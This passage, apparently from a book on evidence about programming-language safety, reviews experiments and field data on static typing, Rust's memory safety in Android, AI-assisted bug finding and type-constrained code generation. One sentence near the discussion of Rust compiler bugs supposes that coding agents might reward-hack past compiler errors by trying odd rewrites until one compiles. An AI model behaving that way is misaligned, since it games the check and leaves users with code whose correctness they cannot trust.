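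Hanenberg taught 49 students a programming language, giving each student either 16 hours of teaching in a dynamically typed version or 18 hours in a statically typed one. The students then had 27 hours to write a scanner, which splits text into words and symbols, and a parser, which checks whether those follow the rules of a grammar. He measured how long each student took to write the scanner and ran 400 tests on each parser.

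The programming-language researcher Philip Wadler reports in a blog post (Wadler (2011), *An experiment about static and dynamic type systems*) that the 25 students with dynamic types finished the scanner in 5.2 hours on average, while the 24 with static types took 7.7 hours (p = 0.04). On the parser, the static group passed 64.5% of the tests and the dynamic group 60.2%, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.40).

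Only 24 of the 49 students wrote a parser whose quality one could compare, and a comparison that small could detect only a large effect. Half of the tests were valid inputs and half were invalid, so a parser that accepted everything would pass 50%. Fourteen students in the dynamic group and 11 in the static group scored no higher than that. If they all scored exactly 50%, the other 11 students in the dynamic group averaged about 73%, and the other 13 in the static group about 77%.

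Readers of Wadler's post objected that one person can keep a small parser in their head, and that static types help most with big changes, other people's code and code written long ago. Hanenberg's next experiments addressed some of these objections.

### The same people in both languages

Programmers differ in speed, by as much as a factor of ten in some reports, and this variation can hide a moderate effect of the language. Hanenberg's group therefore had each participant work in two languages, so that each person served as their own comparison. The languages were Java, which has static types, and Groovy, a related language that lets programmers write almost the same code without the types. Participants worked in a plain text editor because Eclipse, a popular editor, supported Java much better than Groovy.

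In *Static Type Systems (Sometimes) have a Positive Impact on the Usability*, Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues (2012) gave 27 people five tasks that involved calling unfamiliar code documented only by its source. People were faster with static types on three tasks and faster with dynamic types on two, although the researchers had expected static types to do no harm. Static types seemed to help when the task involved many types or complicated ones. On simple tasks, people with static types read the code more systematically, which took longer.

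*An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013) describes a larger experiment on maintaining existing code. Of the 36 people recruited, 30 were students, and 33 people finished. They worked on a small video game of about 1,300 lines. In five tasks, participants had to find and use the right classes among unfamiliar ones. In two others they had to repair a type error, and in two more a semantic error, where the types are correct but the program does the wrong thing. The researchers timed each task until the program passed its tests.

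Each participant did all nine tasks in one language and then again in the other, so people were likely to be quicker the second time. To make the repetition less obvious, the researchers renamed everything in the Java version so that the game looked like an email program. They also randomly assigned participants to start with Groovy or Java.

Suppose a task takes 20 minutes in Groovy and 15 in Java, and practice saves 5 minutes on the second attempt. People who begin with Groovy take 20 minutes and then 10 in Java, so Java looks twice as fast. People who begin with Java take 15 minutes in each language, so the languages look equal. The researchers would count this result in Java's favor, because practice helped each language once and Java was still faster overall. If practice saved 8 minutes instead, each group would be faster in whichever language it used second, and the researchers would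 draw no conclusion.

The table gives the median times in minutes. People who began with Groovy were faster in Java on every task, so the table shows the faster language only for those who began with Java.

| Task | Java | Groovy | Faster for those who began with Java | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 classes | 8.0 | 9.6 | neither | Java |
| Find 4 classes | 9.5 | 9.4 | Groovy | none |
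| Find 6 classes | 11.9 | 16.8 | neither | Java |
| Find 8 classes | 11.9 | 14.7 | neither | Java |
| Find 12 classes | 11.2 | 17.4 | Java | Java |
| Type error, nearby | 3.3 | 13.6 | Java | Java |
| Type error, distant | 1.9 | 12.5 | Java | Java |
| Semantic error 1 | 16.9 | 10.7 | Groovy | none |
| Semantic error 2 | 4.9 | 4.7 | Groovy | none |

Programmers were faster in Java on six of the nine tasks, but only three of those results held whichever language they used first: the two type errors and the search for 12 classes. Hanenberg and colleagues also report that static types do not help with semantic errors. The results don't support that under their own rule, because each group was faster in its second language on both semantic errors, a pattern they call inconclusive.

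Nobody had seen any of the tasks before the first round, so practice on the same task could not have affected its results. The overall difference between the languages in that round was not significant (p > 0.76), although the effect of language varied by task. This is the cleanest test in the experiment, but a weak one, because 33 people were split between two languages.

The renaming also introduced a confounder, because the Java program was always the email client and the Groovy program was always the game. The researchers suspect that two names in the game, `setStart` and `setGoal`, revealed the answer to the four-class task.

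### How much the result depends on the tasks

Participants needed 94 minutes on average for all nine tasks in Java and 130 in Groovy, and nobody took longer in Java. Of the 36 minutes saved, 23 came from the two tasks in which the researchers had planted a type error. Java's compiler shows where such an error is, while a Groovy programmer has to trace it from a failure that may appear far from its cause. The saving would have been larger with five planted type errors and might have vanished with five semantic errors. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a type checker speeds up the repair of type errors. How much that matters depends on how many real bugs are type errors, which an experiment with chosen tasks can't measure.

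The experiment also measured how long people took to reach working code, not how many faults remained in it, because everyone worked until the tests passed. Some older experiments came closer to measuring faults. Mayer and colleagues describe one from 1977 in which John Gannon had 38 people write a program in two purpose-built languages, one with static type checking and one without, and found that the checked programs were more reliable.

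It is also uncertain whether the type checker caused the savings. Java code names the type of every value, and these names help a reader even if no compiler checks them. On the tasks that involved finding classes, the types probably helped more as labels than as a guardrail. Hanenberg's group had also removed hints about types from the variable names, which may have made the Groovy code harder to follow than ordinary Groovy.

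In 1998, Lutz Prechelt and Walter Tichy compared two versions of C to separate the effect of checking types from the effect of displaying them. Both versions displayed the types of a function's inputs, but only one checked them. The 34 participants were faster with checking on one of two tasks, with no significant difference on the other.

The plain text editor is another worry. Petersen, Hanenberg and Robbes (2014) warned that modern editors, which help programmers navigate code and complete names, could drastically change the results. Lars Fischer and Hanenberg tested part of this in 2015 by comparing TypeScript with JavaScript, with and without code completion. People were faster in TypeScript, and It Will Never Work in Theory's *To Type or Not to Type* (2021) presents this as evidence that the benefit comes from the types, not the editor.

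Most participants in these experiments were students. The Shape of Code's *Evidence for the benefits of strong typing, where is it?* (2014) argues that a type checker's warnings may confuse people with under 100 hours of programming more than they help, and that types show their value in large programs. Its author believes in strong typing and blames the small effects partly on the use of inexperienced participants and small programs. Hanenberg and colleagues reply that in some circumstances students give the same results as professionals. Both could be right, but the experiments can't settle the question, because professionals with large programs are the people researchers can least afford to hire for a week.

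### Replaying bugs that were already fixed

Researchers who replay old bugs do not need to hire anyone. Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, used the history of JavaScript projects on GitHub to estimate how many real bugs a type checker would have caught. They tested TypeScript 2.0 and Flow, Facebook's type checker for JavaScript. For each bug, they did the following:

1. Pick a closed issue at random from those with a link to a code change, and confirm by reading it that the change was meant to fix a bug.
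2. Go back to the version of the code just before the fix.
3. Add type annotations to the part of the code that the fix changed, using the bug report, the fix and any documentation to work out which types the programmer intended.
4. Run the checker, and count the bug as detectable if it reports an error there.
5. After ten minutes without an answer, mark the bug as unknown and return to it later.

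In their example, a programmer passes the text `"0"` to a function that adds two numbers, which is the same fault as with the kettles in the online shop. The fix changes `"0"` to `0`, which shows that the function was meant to take numbers. Once the function is annotated to take numbers, both checkers reject the faulty call.

An annotator who knows where a bug is could make it look detectable, even by accident, by adding a wrong annotation. For example, declaring the sum of two numbers to be a boolean would make any type checker report an error, whatever the bug was. Gao, Bird and Barr therefore allowed only annotations that would also fit the correct program. They had no fully annotated correct version to compare against, so they had to rely on judgement.

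The study sampled 400 bugs from 398 projects, rounding up from the 384 needed to represent the roughly 3.9 million closed bug reports in JavaScript projects to within five percentage points. Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.5% to 18.5%. Together the two caught 63, because they mostly caught the same bugs.

One of the three researchers judged most of the bugs. All three independently judged 80 of them, once for each of the two checkers, and all agreed on 138 of the 160 decisions. That is good agreement, but most bugs were undetectable, so someone who always answered "undetectable" would also have agreed with the others most of the time.

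In 186 of the 337 bugs that neither checker caught, the code did not do what the specification required. The next largest group involved text with the wrong content, such as a bad web address. A type checker can check that an address is text but not that it is the right address.

The checker's settings mattered a great deal. TypeScript 1.8 allowed any value to be missing without reporting an error. Version 2.0 added an option, `strictNullChecks`, that makes programmers handle missing values explicitly. With it, TypeScript caught 22 bugs that version 1.8 missed, so the older version would have caught only 38, or 9.5%. A team that adopts TypeScript but leaves this option off gets a considerably weaker guardrail.

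### Which bugs reach the sample

The sample contains only bugs that were committed to a public project and later reported and fixed. It omits mistakes that the programmer's own tests or a colleague's review had already caught. Many of those are probably type errors, because code with a type error often fails as soon as it runs.

For the invented agent described earlier, only 2 of the 20 mistakes that got past the tests were type errors. Replaying those 20 would show a type checker catching 10% of bugs, although it would have stopped 60% of all the agent's mistakes. Only the 10% figure measures what the checker adds to the tests.

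Gao, Bird and Barr call their 15% an underestimate because it leaves out these private mistakes. It does underestimate the share of all mistakes a checker would catch, but private mistakes hurt nobody, so the share of public bugs is more useful for judging how much harm a checker prevents. Even public bugs often cause little harm. Only about 7 of the 63 detectable bugs had been present in a released version. Without knowing how many of the other 337 bugs had also been released, we can't calculate what share of released bugs a checker would stop.

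Some features of the design push the estimate up. The researchers knew where each bug was and put annotations there, so the 15% estimate applies to a team that annotates its code thoroughly and acts on every error. Real teams use `any`, and some ignore warnings. Bugs that crash a program are also easier to notice than ones that quietly produce a wrong number or skip a permission check, so type errors may make up a larger share of the fixed bugs than of all the bugs in public code. Gao, Bird and Barr see no reason why their selection should favour bugs that type checkers can detect or ones they can't, but this difference in visibility seems a plausible reason.

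A replay also holds the programmer's behaviour fixed. It shows that a checker would have flagged the bug in the code as written. A team that had used the checker from the start might have written fewer tests because it trusted the compiler, or attempted more ambitious changes, and could have had more or fewer bugs in total.

Even so, 15% is the most direct estimate so far of what a type checker adds for human programmers. When Gao, Bird and Barr showed it to an engineering manager at Microsoft, the manager said a change that cut committed bugs by 10% or more was a "no-brainer" unless it did something like double development time. Detecting the average detectable bug with TypeScript took only 2.4 tokens (words or symbols) of annotations and about five minutes, but this too assumes that the rest of the project already had types.

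### The same method in Python

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects*, repeated the exercise with mypy, a type checker for Python. They took 400 issues that developers had labelled as defects and fixed between 2015 and 2018 in 210 projects. They also tightened the rule against bad annotations by requiring the same annotations to produce an error in the faulty code and none in the fixed code.

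Mypy caught 43 of the 400 issues, or 10.75%. After reading the issues, the researchers judged that only 219 reported something broken, and the rest were mostly improvements and new features. Mypy caught 33 of the 219, or 15%. The 15% figure is more comparable to the JavaScript result, because Gao, Bird and Barr had removed feature requests before they began.

The close match is partly luck, since with 219 bugs the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 20%. A quarter of the 400 issues also came from one project, Ansible, a tool for managing servers, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Seven of the 43 catches involved confusion between text and raw bytes, a common problem in Python 2 that Python 3 largely removed by keeping the two apart. The largest group, 14 of the 43, were missing values the code did not handle, a weakness that `strictNullChecks` addresses in TypeScript.

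Khan and colleagues also found no significant difference in experience between developers who introduced type errors and those who introduced other bugs. They measured experience by earlier commits and reviews in projects with at least 1,000 commits, so beginners were probably rare. Still, type errors in mature projects do not seem to be mainly a newcomer's mistake, which makes the use of students in the experiments a little less worrying.

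### When the proxies disagree

If TypeScript would have caught 15% of public JavaScript bugs, one might expect TypeScript projects to have fewer bugs. Bogner and Merkel (2022), in *To Type or Not to Type?*, went back to comparing whole projects to find out. They collected 299 JavaScript and 305 TypeScript applications from GitHub, with more than 16 million lines of code between them, and left out libraries and frameworks to keep the projects similar. They measured four things:

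| Average per project | JavaScript | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells per 1,000 lines | 25.5 | 13.4 |
| Cognitive complexity per 1,000 lines | 322 | 90 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Days to resolve a bug report | 31.9 | 33.0 |

A code smell is a pattern that suggests poor quality, and cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow. TypeScript looks much better on both but worse on bug fixes, and the times to resolve a bug are nearly the same. A researcher who looked only at the first two rows would have concluded that static types were clearly better.

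An automated tool produces the scores for smells and complexity, and neither score measures failures that affected users. Dividing by lines also slightly favours TypeScript, because type declarations add lines with little logic, though that could hardly explain a gap this large. Bogner and Merkel suggest that experienced developers may choose TypeScript more often and write tidier code in any language.

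For the bug-fix row, Bogner and Merkel tested whether TypeScript projects had a smaller share of fixes than JavaScript projects, and reported that they did not (p = 0.99). Their published test statistic implies that the TypeScript share was higher, by far more than chance would explain. If TypeScript prevented 15% of bug fixes, as Gao, Bird and Barr estimated, and nothing else differed, the share would fall from 12.6% in JavaScript projects to about 11% in TypeScript projects. The TypeScript share was 20.6%, so some other influence must be several times larger than the estimated effect, unless TypeScript itself causes bugs.

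The median TypeScript application had 738 stars and 11,200 lines of code, while the median JavaScript one had 84 stars and 7,200 lines. TypeScript projects also had almost three times as many issues in total, which may mean their developers document problems more carefully. Bogner and Merkel found no correlation between stars and the share of fixes, so popularity alone doesn't explain the gap.

Labelling commits by keyword caused a lot of trouble in the 2014 study, but it is a smaller worry in Bogner and Merkel's. They searched for "bug" and "fix", read 500 of the commits they found, and judged that only 6% contained no bug fix. They did not measure how many real fixes the search missed, so TypeScript projects could still look buggier if their developers write clearer commit messages.

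They also compared the TypeScript projects with each other. An average project used `any` about once in every 100 lines. Projects that used it more had slightly more code smells, more complex code and slower bug resolution, but not a larger share of bug fixes (correlation −0.04). This is mild evidence against a large effect of type checking. Even if type checking made 15% of bug fixes unnecessary, the effect could be hard to see because differences in how teams record their work would hide it. The researchers counted only explicit uses of `any` and did not compare projects by how strict their compiler settings were.

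Bogner and Merkel say that their results directly contradict those of Gao, Bird and Barr, but both studies can be right. Gao, Bird and Barr replayed particular bugs to test whether a checker would have flagged them in code that stayed the same. Bogner and Merkel tested whether projects that chose TypeScript record fewer fixes than projects that did not. The replay is better evidence of what the checker does, because much less else varies.

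### From people to agents

Coding agents suit Hanenberg's design better than students do. An agent can do the same task in Java and then in Groovy, in separate sessions, with no memory of the first attempt. Researchers would not need to rename a video game or work out how much practice had helped, and they could randomise the sessions and repeat them far more times than volunteers would tolerate.

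The remaining problem is that a model may have seen far more code in one language than in the other during training, or even the published solution to the task. Hanenberg invented Purity to avoid differences in familiarity among programmers. A purpose-built language would also make both versions equally unfamiliar to a model, but the result would be about a language that nobody uses.

The figures for people may not apply to AI agents. The 15% covers mistakes that people made and did not catch in testing or review. An agent may make type errors more or less often, and it can run the tests many times before submitting anything, so different mistakes would remain. Static types may also save an agent less time than they saved people. Hanenberg and colleagues found that people without static types switched between files more often, but an agent can search a whole project in seconds.

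The replay method needs little change to work on AI-written code. Researchers could collect bugs that agents introduced and somebody later fixed, go back to the code before each fix, and run a checker on it. The sample would again include only bugs that somebody noticed.

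## Rust in Android and the count of memory-safety vulnerabilities

The replays show what a type checker would have caught in old code, but not what happens when a large organisation uses a stricter language for years. Google has done this with Android, its phone operating system, by writing more and more of the new code in Rust instead of C and C++. The difference in memory-safety vulnerabilities is so large that many of the objections to the GitHub study matter much less here. This is the strongest field evidence that a language can reduce a harmful class of error, though the headline figure of a thousandfold reduction comes from a rather loose comparison.

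### Google's figures

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The usual share in the industry is about 70%, and Android's share was above that in 2019.

A falling share does not by itself show that memory bugs became rarer. If Android had 70 memory-safety vulnerabilities among 100 in one year and 70 among 350 in another, the share would fall from 70% to 20% even though the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities stayed the same. The share also covers all the code in Android, including Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too, so the decline can't all be due to Rust.

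Vulnerability density, the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code, is a more direct measure. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, a density of 0.2. Vander Stoep gives a historical density of about 1,000 for Android's C and C++ code. The ratio is about 5,000, which he states more cautiously as "more than 1000x".

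The single Rust bug was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images. Code in an `unsafe` block could write past the end of a buffer, and The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 because an attacker might have used the bug to run code remotely. Google fixed it before any public release contained it, but still gave it a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, CVE-2025-48530, so that the patch would get priority.

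Scudo, Android's memory allocator, had already made the bug harmless on many phones. It puts inaccessible areas called guard pages around large blocks of memory, so a program that writes past the end of a block crashes instead of corrupting the memory next to it. The crash also helped Google notice the bug. Scudo protects C and C++ code in the same way, so it does not obviously bias the comparison in Rust's favour.

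### What chance can explain

One bug is a very small count, and a reader might reasonably wonder whether Google was just lucky. The usual way to check is to treat the count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events occur when λ are expected. The 95% interval for λ runs from the value at which seeing one or more bugs would have a probability of only 2.5% to the value at which seeing one or none would:

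```
lower end:  1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025           λ ≈ 0.025
upper end:  e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025     λ ≈ 5.57
```

Dividing by 5 million lines gives 0.005 to 1.1 bugs per million lines. The ends of this interval differ by a factor of about 220, but even the upper end is about 900 times lower than the density for C and C++. At the C and C++ density, Google would have expected about 5,000 bugs in that much code, so chance alone can't explain why there was only one.

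The count has arguably grown since Vander Stoep's post. A month later, in December 2025, the Linux project published CVE-2025-68260, a flaw in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that the parts of Android use to communicate. The driver removed entries from a list in an `unsafe` block. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-68260*, this is safe only if no other thread is changing the same links at the same time. The comment above the code justifying the removal wrongly assumed that an entry is never in any list but its owner's.

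People disagree about how serious the bug was. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, wrote that it only causes a crash (gregkh, 2025), while OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) lists a score of 7.8, with high ratings for possible loss of confidentiality and integrity as well. Kroah-Hartman also noted that this was the first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel, and that 159 CVEs for the kernel's C code came out the same day. That comparison means little without the number of lines in each language, because nearly all of the kernel is C.

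The driver is part of the kernel, so it may not belong in Google's 5 million lines, but the table shows the result if it does. The table also has a row for `unsafe` blocks alone, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines.

| What is counted | Bugs | Bugs per million lines | 95% interval | How many times lower than C and C++, at the interval's upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrabbyAVIF bug, all Rust | 1 | 0.2 | 0.005 to 1.1 | 900 |
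| CrabbyAVIF and Binder bugs, all Rust | 2 | 0.4 | 0.05 to 1.4 | 700 |
| CrabbyAVIF bug, `unsafe` blocks only | 1 | 5 | 0.13 to 28 | 36 |

These intervals are accurate only if bugs are independent. Bugs cluster, because a programmer who misunderstands a rule may break it in several places. The correct intervals are therefore somewhat wider.

### Why unsafe code did so well

The last row of the table is surprising because one would expect Rust's advantage to shrink a great deal in `unsafe` blocks, where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's work. If the compiler prevented every memory bug in the other 96% of the code, and a line of `unsafe` Rust were as risky as a line of C, the density would be 4% of 1,000, or 40 bugs per million lines. That would be a 25-fold reduction, and Google would have found about 200 bugs by now.

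Vander Stoep concludes that `unsafe` Rust is much safer than C and suggests some likely reasons. An `unsafe` block keeps most of Rust's checks. Programmers usually wrap the risky code in a small interface, so a reviewer can judge it without reading the whole program, and reviewers look harder at code marked `unsafe`. These reasons are plausible, and the last two are in a sense benefits of the language, since C has no keyword that marks risky code for reviewers. But part of the gap may come from an unfair comparison, which would also inflate the figure for safe code.

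The Rust compiler checks AI-written code just as it checks human-written code, but an AI agent may not match Google's engineers in keeping `unsafe` code to 4% and reviewing code carefully. If an agent put 20% of its code in `unsafe` blocks, and wrote those lines as badly as Android's historical C, memory-safety vulnerabilities would fall only fivefold. An AI-written port such as Bun's, from Zig to Rust, may have a very different share of `unsafe` code from Android's.

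### What the interval leaves out

The interval accounts only for random variation. It would be just as narrow if Google had compared its newest, simplest Rust with its oldest, most dangerous C. Vander Stoep does not break down the C and C++ figure by component or age.

Age probably matters most. Vander Stoep's chart of Google's own Android code shows very little Rust before 2023, so people have had only a few years to find bugs in most of the Rust code. If searchers found a tenth of the remaining memory bugs each year, they would have found 19% of the bugs in two-year-old code and 72% of those in twelve-year-old code. That difference alone would make the older code look almost four times worse, and adjusting for it would shrink the 900-fold gap to about 240-fold.

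Programmers also tend to use Rust for new services and libraries, while much of the old C and C++ handles files and messages from untrusted sources, where attackers look first. Some Rust code does this too, such as CrabbyAVIF, which decodes images from any source. The engineers who learned Rust early may also be unusually careful.

Extra scrutiny of `unsafe` blocks can raise or lower the count of memory-safety vulnerabilities. Stricter review before a change is merged lowers the count by removing bugs, but searching merged code more strictly raises it by finding bugs that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

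Suppose the confounders were large, with age accounting for a factor of 4, the choice of components for 5, the developers for 3 and unequal searching for another 3. Together they would explain a factor of 180, and Rust would still have a fivefold advantage at the upper end of the interval and a 28-fold advantage at Google's own estimate. In the GitHub study, by contrast, a single confounder with a factor of 1.4 would have explained the whole difference between C++ and Clojure.

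The true effect of the language could easily be ten times smaller than "a thousandfold", but it is much harder to believe that there is no effect.

### Reviews and rollbacks

Google also found that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions before approval than C++ changes of similar size, and currently spend about 25% less time in review. Medium and large Rust changes were about a quarter as likely as their C++ counterparts to be rolled back, meaning that engineers withdrew them after they had joined the codebase, usually because they broke something.

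Here, unlike with vulnerability density, Google controlled for some differences. It compared changes in the same size class, which if anything works against Rust, because Rust needs slightly fewer lines for the same function and a change of a given size therefore does a little more. It also counted only changes by Android platform developers, many of whom write both languages. Rust's rollback rate kept falling as more people adopted the language. If the early results had come from a few enthusiasts, the advantage would probably have faded as ordinary users joined.

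These controls are good, but they don't account for the type of work. The same engineer may write a new, self-contained service in Rust and repair a fifteen-year-old C++ component. The repair is more likely to break something, even if both changes have 200 lines. Comparing each engineer's Rust and C++ changes within new components would be more convincing. Vander Stoep suspects that Rust's gain in review time between 2023 and 2024 came from the team's growing experience with the language, so another team might not see it at first.

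Rollbacks are a broader proxy than memory bugs, and Rust's advantage on them is correspondingly smaller. Memory errors, logic errors, slow code and misunderstandings with other teams can all cause them. A fourfold difference is still impressive, and Rust's other checks, such as making programmers handle missing values, may contribute to it. But the measure includes many faults that a compiler can't stop, and nobody outside Google can tell what proportion they make up.

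### Why a narrow count is more convincing

Users care about all bugs, but a count of memory bugs is more trustworthy evidence of Rust's effect because it follows from how the guardrail works. Anyone who knows Rust's rules can predict that memory bugs will become rare, that the remaining ones will mostly be in `unsafe` code, and that mistakes about what the program should do will not change much. Both bugs described above were in `unsafe` blocks, as predicted. A confounder such as better programmers would be less likely to produce this pattern, because better programmers should make fewer mistakes of every kind.

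*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties that every program should have, such as memory safety, from properties particular to one program, such as a rule that each voter votes only once. A language's designers can build universal properties into the compiler, but they can't know the rules of a program that nobody has written yet. The GitHub study's count of bug fixes combined fixes for violations of both kinds of property.

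A further test, for which Vander Stoep gives no figures, would be to compare the density of other vulnerabilities, such as missing permission checks, in Rust and C++. If those were also a thousand times rarer in Android's Rust, something other than memory safety would have to be contributing, most likely the age of the code or the way people searched it. If they were about equally common in both languages, the case for crediting Rust would be much stronger.

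More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety bugs, so even a perfect guardrail against memory bugs would not have prevented most of the vulnerabilities. The Rust versions of basic Linux commands had 44 security advisories and no memory bugs. The Rust consultancy corrode reports that the largest group of bugs came from checking a file's path in one step and acting on the same path in the next. An attacker can replace part of the path with a link to another file between the two steps, and the command then changes that file with its own higher privileges.

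Rust's ownership rules cover a program's memory but not the file system. The standard library's most convenient functions take a path and look it up again on each call, which makes it easy to overlook that the path may now point to a different file. According to corrode, this is why Ubuntu 26.04, the long-term release, still uses the older versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`.

### The count depends on the search

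The known density of vulnerabilities is the true density multiplied by the share people have found, which depends on how many people looked, with what tools, and for how long. If people had found 80% of the memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's C code and 8% of those in its Rust code, Rust's vulnerability density would look ten times lower relative to C's than it really is.

Researchers have been finding many bugs in Rust code for years. Rudra, a tool by Yechan Bae and colleagues, scanned 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, including two in the language's standard library, according to Georgia Tech. AI agents have now made such searches much cheaper. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had agents audit 19 widely used Rust packages, most of which let Rust programs call libraries written in C or C++.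 The agents found 213 bugs that cause undefined behaviour, where the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. The median audit cost less than $50. The agents also found 11 such bugs in the Rust parts of the Linux kernel.

One example involves ssh2, a package for logging in to remote computers. When a program asks which login methods a server accepts, it receives a pointer to text in memory that belongs to a C library. If the program asks again, the library frees that memory, and printing the first answer reads freed memory. The program itself contains no `unsafe` code. The package's function should have been declared so that the compiler would reject the second request while the first answer was still in use. An agent that avoids `unsafe` entirely could still cause this bug by calling the functions in the wrong order.

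Momeu and Sen also measured how much one search misses. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each audit the same package three times with full guidance. One model found 25 defects that were not already public and the other found 26, with 18 in common.

Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count how many of the next catch have marks. Here, the same method gives an estimate of 25 × 26 / 18, or about 36 defects. But all the audits in the study together found 51, so the estimate was too low by at least 15. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but some defects are far easier to find than others, so two searches that mostly agree may be missing the same hard cases.

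This doesn't mean that Android's Rust hides thousands of memory bugs. One would expect the most memory bugs in packages that wrap C libraries, since `unsafe` code is concentrated there. Searching harder also raises the count for C. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that the company's AI system MDASH, which runs more than 100 specialised agents, helped researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows' networking and authentication code. For Rust's advantage in Android to fall to 25-fold, a search would have to find about 200 memory bugs in the Rust code and no new ones in the C and C++.

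Rust and C programmers also differ in what they record as a vulnerability, so Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against comparing raw CVE counts. In Rust, a safe function is defective if any safe program could misuse it to corrupt memory, even if no existing program does. A C library can document the correct order of calls, and a program that ignores the instructions is then at fault. In C, the ssh2 bug would often count as the caller's mistake. This difference makes Rust look worse in public databases, while the age of the code biases the comparison in the opposite direction.

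### Bugs in the guardrail itself

Rust's memory-safety guarantee depends on its standard library and compiler, which most programmers never check. In 2026, researchers used AI to search both.

*Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used a research version of MDASH to find several memory-safety bugs in the standard library, some of which a program written entirely in safe Rust can trigger. Much of the library consists of `unsafe` code behind safe functions, and Bae traces the bugs to three kinds of misplaced trust.

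One kind of memory-safety bug occurs when a library's code relies on other code not to panic. A panic is Rust's controlled way of stopping after an error, and it cleans up memory as it stops. If a panic interrupts `unsafe` code halfway through moving a value, the cleanup may free the same memory twice. Another kind occurs when the library relies on code that its user supplies. For example, a user's type might report that it holds ten items and then produce twelve, so `unsafe` code that reserved space for ten would write past the end. The last kind occurs when the library relies on the operating system to behave exactly as expected.

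The Rust compiler had flaws as well. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which Anthropic's security research group, the Frontier Red Team, tested. In one, according to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), the team asked the model Claude to prove a program correct and treated every point where the proof failed as a possible bug. When Claude tried to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, it found several dozen counterexamples, including a five-line program with no `unsafe` code that reads freed memory.

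The program takes a reference to an item in a table, then moves the item's row away and frees it while still working out the item's column. The compiler should detect that the reference now points to freed memory, but it doesn't. Volunteers traced the fault to a change from April 2019, so it had been there for more than seven years. Rust's maintainers have about 178 similar soundness problems open. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes another, reported in October 2026, which also lets safe code read freed memory.

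These bugs disprove the claim that safe Rust can never touch invalid memory, but they probably make little difference to a count like Android's. Anthropic calls its findings bugs, not vulnerabilities in the usual sense, and the Rust project says that exploiting the older flaw takes deliberately malicious code. Nobody had reported that seven-year-old flaw until an AI found it, which suggests that people seldom write such code by accident. Agents could write it more often if they reward-hack past compiler errors, trying odd rewrites until one compiles, but there is no evidence yet that they trigger these bugs by accident.

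Faisal reports that the same search method found more than 100 soundness bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. The verifier is also a guardrail, and a harder search finds bugs in guardrails as it does in other software.

A valid proof covers every input, so it doesn't depend on how long anyone searched for bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook et al.) describes a project to prove that the library contains no undefined behaviour. The job is enormous because the library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks, but AI is reducing the effort such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The attempts exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.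 However, a proof covers only the property specified, so a proof of memory safety would not have found the file-path bugs in Ubuntu's commands.

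## The same model with and without a type checker

Google's engineers chose which parts of Android to write in Rust, which makes it harder to compare that code with their C and C++. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by giving it the same task twice, once with a guardrail and once without. In such experiments, the guardrail usually removes most of the errors it checks for. The number of correct programs rises too, but often by much less.

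### Blocking a wrong token before the model writes it

A language model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Nothing in this process prevents the software from picking a token that makes a type error unavoidable.

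Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, added a check to every draw:

1. The software draws a token.
2. A checker works out whether the code so far, with this token added, could still grow into a well-typed program.
3. If it could, the token stays and the model moves on to the next one.
4. If it could not, the software sets that token's probability to zero, scales up the others to fill the gap, and draws again.
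5. The model may stop only when the code is a complete, well-typed program.

An ordinary compiler can't do step 2, because it rejects almost every unfinished program. The researchers therefore wrote their own checker for part of TypeScript. As it reads the code, it tracks which variables exist, their types, and the type the next expression must have.

In the paper's example, a model is writing a function that decides whether a piece of text is a whole number. It has converted the text to a number called `num` and has just written `parseInt(num`. The built-in function `parseInt` takes text, so `num` has to be converted back to text for the code to be correct.

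| Possible next piece | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocked | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | blocked | It makes the name `number`, and no such variable exists |
| `()` | blocked | `num` is a number, and a program can't call a number |
| `, 10)` | blocked | It gives `parseInt` a number where it needs text |
| `.toString()` | allowed | It turns the number into text |

A checker based only on TypeScript's grammar would block only the semicolon. Without the type checker, the model CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10)`, and the program did not compile.

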